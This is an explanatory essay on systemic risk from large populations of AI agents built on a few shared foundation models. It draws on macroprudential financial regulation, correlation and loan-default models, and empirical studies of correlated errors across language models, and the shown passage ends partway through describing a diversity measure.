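# Systemic risk from many individually compliant AI agents built on shared models

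## What macroprudential oversight is and why it bears on AI agents

Macroprudential oversight is financial regulation that aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable. Regulators developed it because older rules cover one bank or fund at a time, and firms that are each sound can still fail together. AI agents may now pose a similar problem, since many firms deploy them but most of the agents run on a handful of underlying models.

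Suppose several thousand advice agents, sold by a dozen competing firms, manage people's savings. One morning a news agency reports that a large lender has postponed its annual accounts. The agents all process the report through the same AI model, which produces a pessimistic assessment. Each agent checks its client's risk limit, calculates that the client should hold fewer shares, and places a sell order before the market opens. Every order complies with the client's limit and includes a sensible written reason. A supervisor who reviewed any one file would find nothing to correct. But the orders arrive together, there are few buyers, and prices fall much further than the news would justify.

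The conditions for this systemic risk already exist. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% reported using AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to assist with portfolio decisions.

The shared model in this example is a foundation model, a large AI model trained once on broad data and then used as the base for many products. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps (here, placing orders). An agent is individually compliant if, considered alone, it meets every test, rule and risk limit that applies to it or its deployer. All the agents in the example are individually compliant. They also form a monoculture, meaning a population in which most members run on the same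 or very similar models.

### Sound banks in an unsound system

Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, distinguished microprudential from macroprudential regulation in a 2000 speech to banking supervisors, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*. Microprudential regulation aims to make individual institutions less likely to fail, mainly to protect their depositors. Macroprudential regulation aims to limit the cost to the economy when a significant part of the financial system is in distress. Crockett compared the system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor gives each security equal and separate attention, whereas a macroprudential supervisor watches the portfolio as a whole, and so has to consider which securities fall at the same time.

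Microprudential supervisors tend to compare a bank with its peers and investigate the outliers. Crockett pointed out that this assumes the average is correct. Comparing AI agents with their peers has much the same weakness. An agent whose decisions match those of a thousand others on the same model will look normal, even when all of them are wrong.

Crockett disputed the maxim that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". He thought that keeping every bank sound was more than stability requires, because the occasional failure of a single bank is not the problem. He also thought it might not be enough, because the way each bank keeps itself sound affects the others. The maxim therefore involves a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part is true of the whole.

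Suppose a bank holds securities worth 100, funded with 10 of its owners' capital and 90 of debt, under a rule that caps its holdings at ten times capital. If prices fall by 1%, the securities are worth 99, the debt is still 90, and capital is down to 9. The cap is now 90, so the bank must sell securities worth 9, or about 9% of what it holds. If one bank does this, prices hardly move and the bank is safer. If every holder of those securities follows the same rule, about 9% of their combined holdings goes on sale at once, which lowers prices further and pushes each of them over the cap again. The holders comply with the rule throughout, and they sell because it requires them to.

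UK regulators have seen a safety test for individual firms become a hazard to the market in which they all sold. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they suspended the "resilience test" for life insurers for several weeks. The test required each firm to show that it would stay solvent if the market fell another 25%. When shares fell again in the summer of 2002, the regulator diluted the test to prevent forced sales by the big insurers. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) recounts both interventions.

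Clement (2010), in *The term "macroprudential"*, traced the word to the minutes of a June 1979 meeting of the Cooke Committee, the forerunner of today's Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The concern then was the rapid growth of bank lending to developing countries. A Bank of England paper from that October gave a still useful example of lending growth that may look sustainable at each bank when it is unsustainable in total. The term was then rarely used, and mostly in internal BIS papers. Clement's internet search found about 5,000 references from 2000 to the end of 2007, and 123,000 from January 2008 onwards.

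The financial crisis changed thinking about regulation because highly regulated institutions in regulated countries were at the heart of it. In *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) therefore rejected a popular explanation that regulation had not reached far enough, and argued that spreading the same rules over more firms would repeat the error. They wanted rules that took account of a firm's effect on the system, including separate rules for institutions that are "systemic in a herd", meaning too small to threaten the system alone but dangerous in numbers because they move together. Governments accepted much of the diagnosis. In 2010 the United States set up its Financial Stability Oversight Council and the European Union set up its Systemic Risk Board. The UK announced an interim Financial Policy Committee in February 2011 (Policy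 Exchange, *Financial policy monetary policy and macroprudential regulation*, 2011).

AI agents probably fit best in the financial category "systemic in a herd," which covers institutions that are too small to threaten the system alone but can do so when many of them act alike. No single advice agent is large enough to deserve a regulator's attention.

Clement also describes two dimensions of macroprudential policy. The time dimension concerns procyclicality, the tendency of rules or behaviour to strengthen a boom or slump already under way. The cross-sectional dimension concerns how risk is distributed across the system at one moment, especially through common exposures, where many parties depend on the same thing and one fault affects them all. Reliance on a shared model is a common exposure, and the forced selling in the arithmetic above is procyclical. The hypothetical example of the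 advice agents involves both.

### Exogenous and endogenous risk

Danielsson and Shin's distinction between exogenous and endogenous risk explains why testing each firm separately misses systemic risk. Exogenous risk comes from shocks outside the system, such as an earthquake, while endogenous risk comes from shocks that the system itself generates or amplifies. Endogenous risk appears wherever individuals react to their environment and their actions also change it.

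Danielsson and Shin's illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which opened on 10 June 2000, began to sway violently within moments, and then stayed closed for more than 18 months. A walking person pushes sideways with a force of about 25 newtons, once per second in each direction. The engineers had reason to ignore this force, since one person's push to the left cancels another's push to the right, and the chance that a thousand people walking at random fall into step is practically zero. But that calculation assumes that people step independently. When a bridge moves, everyone on it feels the same movement and adjusts their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushes the bridge further. Danielsson and Shin wrote that, given a gust of wind and enough people, the probability of walking in step is close to one. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly with up to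 156 pedestrians but rose sharply with ten more.

No pedestrian did anything wrong, and each one's gait could have passed an inspection. The threshold is also hard to anticipate from experience, because the first 156 people give little warning of what will happen when ten more join them.

Danielsson and Shin illustrated the same point with gambling. A roulette player can learn from past spins because bets do not affect the wheel, whereas a poker player faces opponents who respond. Risk models that estimate losses from past prices treat the market as roulette. This does little harm on calm days, but the models fail in a crisis, when prices depend on what other traders do. They argued that this is how the 1987 stock market crash became so deep. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) applies the distinction to AI. Machine learning is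 good at measuring exogenous risk, for which data are plentiful, but it has few examples of endogenous risk to learn from, since a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in about one year out of 43.

In most tests of AI agents, a developer runs one agent on recorded or simulated tasks and scores it. These tests don't capture how conditions would change if thousands of copies acted at the same time. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although they will soon interact, and that a system may work as intended locally while contributing to significant harm globally.

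But a spiral requires both of Danielsson and Shin's conditions, and many agents do not meet the second. An agent that sorts one person's email reacts to its environment but barely changes anyone else's. A million such agents can still share a fault, but they will not set off a spiral of reactions to one another.

Two similar words keep these cases apart. Systematic risk is risk that many members of a population share, and which therefore does not average out as the population grows. Systemic risk is the risk that the system as a whole stops working. An insurer with 10,000 houses on one flood plain carries a systematic risk; the risk becomes systemic if the insurer's collapse would halt mortgage lending across the country. In the same way, a quirk that makes every agent on a model misread a certain date format is systematic and mostly a nuisance. Much loose talk about AI monoculture slides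 from the first word to the second without showing how the shared error would bring anything down. (EU AI law uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.)

### How concentrated the supply of models is

Nobody publishes a count of how many agents share a model, so Kohli, an independent researcher who simulated a market full of advice agents, used two stand-ins. For consumers, he used shares of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 from the web-analytics firm StatCounter, which gave one provider 80.5% and the next two 10.9% and 5.9%. For businesses, he used an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures of spending on models in December 2025, in which the three largest providers had 40%, 27% and 21%.

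The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. It equals 1 when one provider has the whole market and 0.2 when five providers have equal shares. Kohli's figures are 0.66 for the consumer market and about 0.28 for the enterprise market. The reciprocal gives the equivalent number of equal-sized providers, which is about 1.5 for the consumer market and about 3.5 for the enterprise market. The enterprise figure is the better guide for the advice firms in the opening example, since firms buy access to models directly. The consumer figure applies to savers who ask a chatbot what to do.

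Both figures are rough proxies, and Kohli expects the consumer one to understate the problem because several consumer products run on the same underlying models. The figures measure chatbot conversations and enterprise spending, but the quantity of interest is decisions, and a cheap model makes more decisions per dollar than an expensive one. The figures can also overstate the problem, because a provider sells several models and versions, and two of its customers may use different ones. The index also treats different providers as unrelated. Danielsson (2026), in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that even open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide diversity, because developers train them on much the same data. He adds that financial institutions also rely on the same few data vendors, which no index of model providers measures.

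The concentration is likely to last. Hammond and colleagues attribute it to the cost of building the best models, which only well-resourced developers can afford, but also note that newcomers have recently produced competitive models more cheaply.

### Where the concern came from and how the harm could arise

Financial authorities were discussing AI and financial stability before today's chatbots existed, for example in the Financial Stability Board's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017). The best-known argument about uniformity is in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), by Lily Bailey and Gary Gensler, then an MIT professor and later chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They warned that broad adoption of deep learning could make the financial system more uniform and interconnected, and that existing rules would probably fall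 short. In a summary for MIT's business school, *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, Vereckey highlights two points that remain relevant. Gensler and Bailey drew a comparison with the years before 2008, when the industry relied on three credit rating agencies to judge complex debt. They also warned that standardised advice chatbots could push clients into the same decisions across an entire asset class.

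Bommasani and colleagues generalised the argument a year later. They compared a flaw in a foundation model, which affects every sector that adopts the model, to a defect in a part that many car or aeroplane makers use. They also said that such homogenisation is not inevitable, and that researchers still had to find out how far a shared base leads to shared failures in the products adapted from it. Hammond and colleagues then extended the concern from models that answer questions to agents that take actions, and listed correlated failure among the risks of large agent populations.

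*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, observed that current AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, focus on protecting individuals and shielding firms from legal liability, and may not go far enough on systemic risk. In May 2026, an Atlanta Fed conference panel, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, still asked whether common AI models could drive new forms of herding.

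"Herding" in these discussions covers several ways that individually compliant agents could fail together. First, agents may share errors because the model under all of them gets the same thing wrong. Danielsson's slides add that a supervisor who uses the same model has the same blind spot, and may take everybody's agreement as evidence that the answer is right. Second, agents may herd in the strict sense, setting aside their own information to act as others do. The advice agents in the opening example did not do this, since none of them looked at what the others were doing. Third, there may be feedback, as on the bridge, when agents' actions move the prices or queues they respond to. Fourth, agents may depend on a shared point of failure, such as a provider that suffers an outage or an attack. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) includes a less obvious case, in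 which a provider decides to cut its customers off.

The right remedy depends on which channel is at work. Kohli's simulation goes against the natural reading of the opening example. The shared model mostly made his agents move money from one share to another, which crowded them into the same securities. The selling across the whole market came from automatic risk rules that required every agent to cut its holdings when volatility rose or losses mounted. Making those rules less uniform and slowing trades down reduced that selling a great deal, while spreading clients over more model providers did almost nothing to reduce it. This is one simulation of one market, and its assumptions about how orders move prices affect the result. Still, on this evidence, a regulator who responded to the 80.5% figure by ordering firms to diversify their models might leave the selling on the worst mornings about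 as heavy as before.

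## Why errors from a shared model do not average out

A large population of agents can be more reliable than any one of its members, because one agent's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Pollsters, insurers and lenders all depend on this effect. Errors offset each other only to the extent that they are independent, and agents built on the same foundation model share part of their errors. Even a modest correlation between errors removes nearly all the benefit of having many agents.

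### The variance of an average

Suppose that N agents each estimate what a company's shares are worth. Each agent's error averages zero over many companies and has variance σ², the mean of the squared error. The errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. To find the variance of the average error, take every ordered pair of agents, add up the covariances and divide by N². Each of the N agents paired with itself contributes σ². Each of the N(N − 1) pairs of different agents contributes ρσ². The result is

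[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term comes from the part of each error that is unique to one agent. These parts cancel, so the term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second term comes from the part that all the agents share. Averaging identical errors leaves them unchanged, so this term does not depend on N. It is the risk floor, the part of the aggregate error that remains however many agents join the population.

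If 10,000 agents each make an estimate that is typically off by $10 a share and their errors are independent, the variance of the average is σ²/10,000, and the average is typically off by 10 cents. If the correlation ρ between any two agents' errors is 0.3, the variance is 0.30007σ², and the average is typically off by $5.48, more than half the error of a single agent.

The effective number expresses the same result as a head count. It is the number of fully independent agents whose average would vary as much as the real population's does:

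effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.3, errors average out across 10,000 agents only as well as they would across about 3.3 independent ones. Ten agents already count as 2.7 and a hundred as 3.26. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many agents there are. Weak correlation also matters in a large population. At ρ = 0.01, a value that would be hard to detect between any two agents, 10,000 agents count as 99.

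The formula is an old one from survey sampling, where people in the same village tend to give similar answers. Researchers now apply it to panels of AI models that grade other models' work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling for such panels, and Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.18 independent votes. (He is not the Kohli who simulated the advice agents.)

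The derivation assumes that every pair of agents has the same correlation, but the result also holds with the average correlation in place of ρ if the agents' errors have equal variance. Variance leaves out any constant bias, which is a more serious limitation. If every agent overvalues every company by $5, their average valuation is $5 too high each time, but this changes neither the variance nor the effective number.

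### Rare, large failures

Variance is a poor guide to the rare occasions when very many agents fail together. Banks have the same problem with loans, and the standard tool for it is a model that Oldrich Vasicek developed in technical notes from 1987 and 1991. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, assumes that a borrower defaults when its assets are worth less than its debts. The borrowers' assets partly rise and fall together because they all depend on the economy.

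To apply the model to agents, give each agent a hidden score for the day and say that it fails if the score falls below a threshold. The score is

√ρ · Y + √(1 − ρ) · Z

where Y is a common factor that takes the same value for every agent, and Z is the agent's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution. For borrowers, Y stands for the state of the economy. For agents it could stand for how well the day's inputs suit the model they share. Here ρ is a latent correlation, meaning a correlation between the hidden scores and not between the failures themselves.

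Once Y is fixed, the agents fail independently of one another, each with probability

p(Y) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · Y) / √(1 − ρ)]

where p is the average failure rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a large population the share of agents that fail is then almost exactly p(Y), so all the remaining uncertainty is about Y. If each agent fails 1% of the time, the threshold Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33. The worst value of Y in a thousand days is −3.09. With a latent correlation of 0.2, the expression in square brackets comes to (−2.33 + 1.38)/0.894, or about −1.06, and Φ turns that into a failure rate of 14.6%.

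The table gives the number of failures among 10,000 such agents.

| Outcome | Independent agents | Latent correlation of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 100 | 100 |
| Median day | 100 | 46 |
| 1 day in 10 is at least this bad | 113 | 250 |
| 1 day in 100 | 123 | 750 |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 131 | 1,460 |

The two populations have the same average failure rate, so measuring each agent's failure rate cannot tell them apart. The correlated population has fewer than 100 failures on about 71% of days, and on the median day it has less than half as many failures as the independent one. A supervisor whose records cover only a few months with few failures might well mistake the correlated population for the safer one.

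The correlation between the failures themselves also gives little warning of very bad days. In this example it is only about 0.024, and the effective number is about 41, yet the daily count of failures has a standard deviation of about 155, against 10 for independent agents. If the count followed a normal distribution, the 1-in-1,000 day would bring about 580 failures. The actual figure is two and a half times as high because the distribution has a long tail. Vasicek gives a more extreme example, with the same 1% failure rate and a latent correlation of 0.4. To survive all but one year in a thousand, a lender would need enough capital to cover a loss 11 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.1 under a normal distribution.

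Bank regulators adopted this model for their capital rules. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that in a portfolio of many small loans, the risks peculiar to each borrower tend to cancel, and only system-wide risks materially affect losses. The Committee set the confidence level at 99.9%, which corresponds to the last row of the table. It set the latent correlation for companies between 12% and 24%, depending mainly on how likely they are to default. The risk-weight functions are still in the bank rules, in the chapter *IRB approach*.

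So 0.2 is an ordinary value for corporate lending, but the latent correlation of AI agents' failures might be much lower or much higher. The normal distribution is also borrowed from lending, where it suits an economy that moves gradually from good years to bad ones. A fault in a shared model may be more sudden, with every agent that depends on the affected function going wrong as soon as a faulty update goes out.

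### A shock that reaches every agent

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model the harm done by each agent in a fleet built on one foundation model as the sum of two parts. The first part is specific to the agent and independent of the other agents. The second comes from a common shock, such as a bad model update or a prompt that makes every copy of the model misbehave. This shock occurs with probability p and adds M to the harm the average agent does.

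They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. If q is the share of cases that counts as the worst and m is the average harm that an agent does on its own account, then as the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm approaches

M · p/q + m

while the expected harm is only M · p + m. The first figure is the floor. It exceeds the second for any p above zero, and the number of agents appears in neither.

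In Nagaraj and Lee's example, M is 1, the chance of a shock is 3%, the tail is the worst 5% of days and the agents' own average harm is 0.15. The expected harm is therefore 0.18. The days with a shock are also the worst days, so they make up three fifths of the tail and add 0.6 to the average loss there. This puts the floor on expected shortfall at 0.75, about four times the expected harm. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the common shock, the expected shortfall falls towards the average harm of 0.15 as the fleet grows.

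The theorem assumes that the agents' own harms are independent of one another and of the shock, and that they have the same distribution with finite variance. It also assumes that the average exposure to the shock does not shrink toward zero as the fleet grows, and that the shock has a probability of at most 5%. If the shock were more likely, it would fill the whole of the worst 5%, and the floor would be M + m. In this version of the model, the agents do not react to one another.

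The model assumes a shock that hits every agent, and averaging cannot remove it, so some floor is to be expected. The theorem gives the size of the floor for a given shock, but not how likely or how large such a shock is. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameters as illustrative and call calibration the central open problem, so 0.75 is an example, not an estimate for any real population.

They conclude that policy should limit dependence on any single foundation model in advance. That follows if the shock stays within one model. If their numbers stay the same but the agents are divided equally among ten providers, each with an independent 3% chance of a shock, the floor drops from 0.75 to about 0.32, because two or more providers rarely fail on the same day. If the shock reaches all ten providers, the floor stays at 0.75. How much diversity helps therefore depends on how much of the shared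 error is specific to one provider's models rather than common to all of them.

### What mixing providers removes

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate these two parts for AI trading agents. They first divide each agent's trades into a corrective part, which responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. They then divide the remainder into three:

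- a part that every agent of the same model family shares, from its architecture and training
- a part that every agent in the population shares, whatever its model
- a part peculiar to the one agent

The three parts are independent of one another, and so are the family parts of different families. Two agents from the same family share the population and family parts, so their correlation is the fraction of the total variance that comes from those two parts. Two agents from different families share only the population part. If a large population is divided equally among F families, its risk floor is the population variance plus 1/F of the family variance. Adding families shrinks the family term, just as adding agents shrinks individual error, but leaves the population term unchanged.

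The population part need not have anything to do with AI. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, it came mostly from the agents all starting with the same portfolio. They reached their cash and share limits at similar times and responded alike, whichever model they used. A false story in a news feed that everyone reads would have a similar effect. The scheme has no separate part for similarities between different developers' models that come from training on much the same data. Since the family parts are assumed to be independent, these similarities have to be counted in the population part, which mixing providers cannot reduce.

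Saurabh Kohli, who simulated the advice agents, extended the calculation to providers of unequal size. His first proposition uses three quantities. The personalisation share h is the fraction of the variance in agents' views that comes from the individual client's circumstances. The cross-provider correlation c is the correlation between the views that two providers' models produce before personalisation. H is the Herfindahl index of the providers' market shares.

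H has a convenient second meaning here: it is the probability that two agents picked at random use the same provider. If they do, their views have correlation 1 − h. If they do not, the correlation is (1 − h)c. The average correlation over all pairs is therefore

(1 − h) · [c + (1 − c)H]

and the effective number in a very large population is 1 divided by this. As the providers become more numerous and more equal, H goes to zero and the average correlation falls to (1 − h)c, but no further.

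Kohli puts h at 0.4 and c at 0.48. With the consumer market's Herfindahl index of 0.66, the views of millions of clients' agents are equivalent to those of 2.0 independent investors. With the enterprise market's index of 0.28, the figure is 2.7. Five equal providers would raise it to about 2.9, and even an unlimited number of tiny providers would raise it only to 3.5. His simulation of 1,500 agents gave 1.98 for the consumer case, so the algebra is sound, but the inputs are much less certain.

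The 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues, who gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, and removed the corrective part. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, or about 48% of that variance. This result covers one panel of models on one kind of task. It also averages over all 21 pairs of models, including pairs from the same company, although Kohli uses it as a correlation between companies. Including the same-company pairs probably makes little difference. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four companies, so a panel of seven has only three such pairs. Even if those three correlated perfectly, the average correlation over the other 18 would still be about 0.39.

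The table below applies Kohli's formula to three correlations, to show which of his results depend on the 0.48. The middle column has his results, which use 0.48. The right-hand column uses 0.78, his stress case, which comes from a comparison of how two leading models score sentiment. The left-hand column uses 0.2, an arbitrary low value.

| Effective number of investors | c = 0.2 | c = 0.48 | c = 0.78 |
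| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer concentration | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Enterprise concentration | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Perfect provider diversity | 8.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The consumer figure hardly changes, because most agents use the same provider and it matters little how much the others resemble it. The figure for perfect diversity ranges from 2.1 to 8.3. The finding that today's consumer market contains very few independent views is therefore fairly robust to this input. Whether more providers would barely help is less certain, because that finding depends on a correlation that researchers have measured only a few times.

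Both findings also depend on the personalisation share, for which Kohli gives no data source. If the share were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the consumer market would count as 6.1 investors and a perfectly diverse market as 10.4. The formula treats the personal part as fully independent between clients, which overstates their independence when many have similar ages, incomes and worries. All these figures describe views, which lead to market-wide selling only through the rules agents follow when acting on them.

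### When the shared part is right

Correlation does harm only when the shared component is wrong. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, every agent should buy, and their trades will be perfectly correlated without any of them being an error. In Ross and colleagues' market, adding AI traders brought the price closer to the true value when their information was accurate, and pushed it much further away when they all read the same false commentary.

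A high rate of agreement between agents is therefore not evidence of danger by itself, and the formulas above apply only after someone has separated errors from correct responses. This is difficult outside a simulation because nobody knows the true value. Even Ross and colleagues' remainder is not purely error, since they note that it can include well-reasoned responses to things the price gap does not capture. Their floor of 0.010 applies to the variance of shared behaviour and does not measure how much of that behaviour is mistaken.

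A more accurate model does not always lower the risk floor, ρσ², because it may raise ρ while it lowers σ². If every agent switches to a model that doubles the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6, the floor still falls as long as the typical individual error, σ, shrinks by more than about 29%. Agents that all use one excellent model can therefore have a smaller aggregate error than agents that use a variety of mediocre ones. Benchmark scores are not enough to determine which effect is larger, because they do not measure how one model's errors correlate with another's.

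A new model can reduce the average number of failures and still make the worst days worse. Suppose it halves the failure rate of the 10,000 agents, from 1% to 0.5%, but raises the latent correlation from 0.2 to 0.4. The average falls from 100 failures a day to 50, but failures on the 1-in-1,000 day rise from 1,460 to about 2,110. If every failure costs the same and somebody can always pay, the new model is better because it halves the total cost. If people have to fix the failures and can handle a few hundred a day, the old model may be safer, even though each agent on it fails twice as often.

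## How alike today's models are

The size of the risk floor depends on how strongly different agents' errors correlate, which can be measured only by testing real models. Since 2025, several groups have compared models' answers to the same questions and found that models from different companies share more mistakes than expected by chance. The groups differ on how many more, partly because they define chance differently. They also disagree about whether models from the same company are more alike than models from rival companies.

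### Giving the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so for the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

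On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. One Google model and one model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

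Random picks are a lenient baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If a question has one plausible wrong option and two implausible ones, any two models that answer incorrectly will tend to choose the plausible one, even if they have little else in common. An error that every model makes is still a shared risk, but switching to another model won't remove it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. Averaged over all questions, this is the observed agreement. They then calculate the agreement to expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracies, and define

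CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA stands for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of ten-option questions. If they were unrelated, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and share a wrong answer on another 1%, so the expected agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 65%, CAPA is (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.3. A value of zero means the models are no more alike than their accuracies imply.

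Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both test sets, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Some of it might be due to tempting wrong options. CAPA calculates expected agreement as if errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, but a strong model that no longer makes silly mistakes may choose only the tempting ones when it errs.

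### Whether the provider matters

The trading panel of Ross and colleagues suggests that using several providers would do little to make a firm's agents fail independently. They tested whether the correlation between two models' trades, with the corrective part removed, depended on the pair's average capability or on a shared provider. They measured capability using ratings based on people's votes between rival answers. Capability strongly predicted the correlation (t = 3.94), and the regression explained 47.5% of the variance. A shared provider did not significantly predict it (p = 0.39). The pattern was the same when they measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

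Kim and colleagues found that, with accuracy held fixed, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than two models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Only three of the panel's 21 pairs share a provider, which is enough to detect a huge effect but not one of a few points. Each model also belongs to six pairs, so one erratic model can lower six correlations at once. An ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent and so overstates the certainty of its estimates, and Ross and colleagues describe no adjustment for this.

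The overlap also weakens the paper's capability result, which effectively rests on seven models. The listed models range from a small Llama model that scores 35% on MMLU-Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores 88%. Noise could explain part of the result, because a weak model that trades erratically will correlate poorly with every other model, even when five of its answers are averaged.

In the larger datasets, capability also affects how often models share wrong answers. On Helm, if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they share wrong answers 13.5 points more often, about six times the effect of coming from the same company. In the résumé ratings, the company effect was not statistically significant. Sharing a company most likely has a small effect that is detectable only in large samples.

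Results from newer models fit this reading. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured error correlations among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For comparison, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the correlation between separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions. The last column of the table shows 1/ρ, the upper limit on the effective number.

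| Pairs of agents | Test | Error correlation | Ceiling on effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | Forecasting | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Same family | Mix of four benchmarks | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Different families | Mix of four benchmarks | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Same family | MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Different families | MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 2.6 |

The forecasting study used different models and questions from Chen's, so only the rows that share a test are strictly comparable. In those rows, using models from different families raises the ceiling by at most 0.3.

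Even a larger drop in correlation may not prevent many joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each model wrongly accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share

p² + ρp(1 − p)

One study used a simple classifier to read the verdicts of 15 open-weight models from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

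Under the formula, if p is 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 4.2% to 3.3%. Improving both models so that p falls to 8% has the same effect, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. So a deployer who gives up accuracy to get a model from another family can easily end up worse off.

### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models in a population fail together. Chen measured joint failure directly by giving 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%.

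Chen then fitted the kind of single-factor model that Vasicek developed for loans and estimated a latent correlation of 0.78, far above the 0.12 to 0.24 that the Basel Committee assumes for companies. Even so, the fitted model predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on only 2.1% of the problems, about two fifths of the actual figure. A version with a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%. These results support the suspicion that the normal distribution understates how often AI models all fail at once. The evidence is thin, because it rests on only seventeen problems and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

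The 0.78 also partly reflects difficulty, since a hard problem is hard for every model. Guneet Kohli tried to separate out this effect in a panel of nine model judges deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. Majority voting was right 72% of the time, 22 points below what independent judges of the same quality would have achieved. Kohli grouped the items by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them, and difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the shortfall (13.5% with finer groups). This test probably understates the role of difficulty, because items can be hard for models without being hard for people.

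These figures apply to agents that all face the same question, as the advice agents did when they read the same news report. If ten thousand agents each processed different invoices, their failures on a given day would correlate less, because they would not all face the same hard invoice.

### Choosing models that fail differently

If providers are a poor guide to diversity, a better one might come from the text that models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this with 38 models. They collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts and scored each pair of models as follows:

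1. Take one model's answer and the other's, and compress each with a program like those that make zip files. Then join the two texts and compress them together. If they share phrasing and structure, the joint file is not much bigger than one of the separate files.
2. Subtract the smaller separate file's size from the joint file's size, and divide by the larger separate file's size. With separate files of 400 and 500 bytes and a joint file of 750, the distance is 350/500, or 0.7.
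3. Shuffle the bytes of both answers and measure the distance again. Shuffling keeps the length and the mix of characters but destroys the order.
4. Use the shuffled distances to predict the real ones across all pairs. The part of the real distance that this leaves unexplained, averaged over the prompts, is the diversity score.

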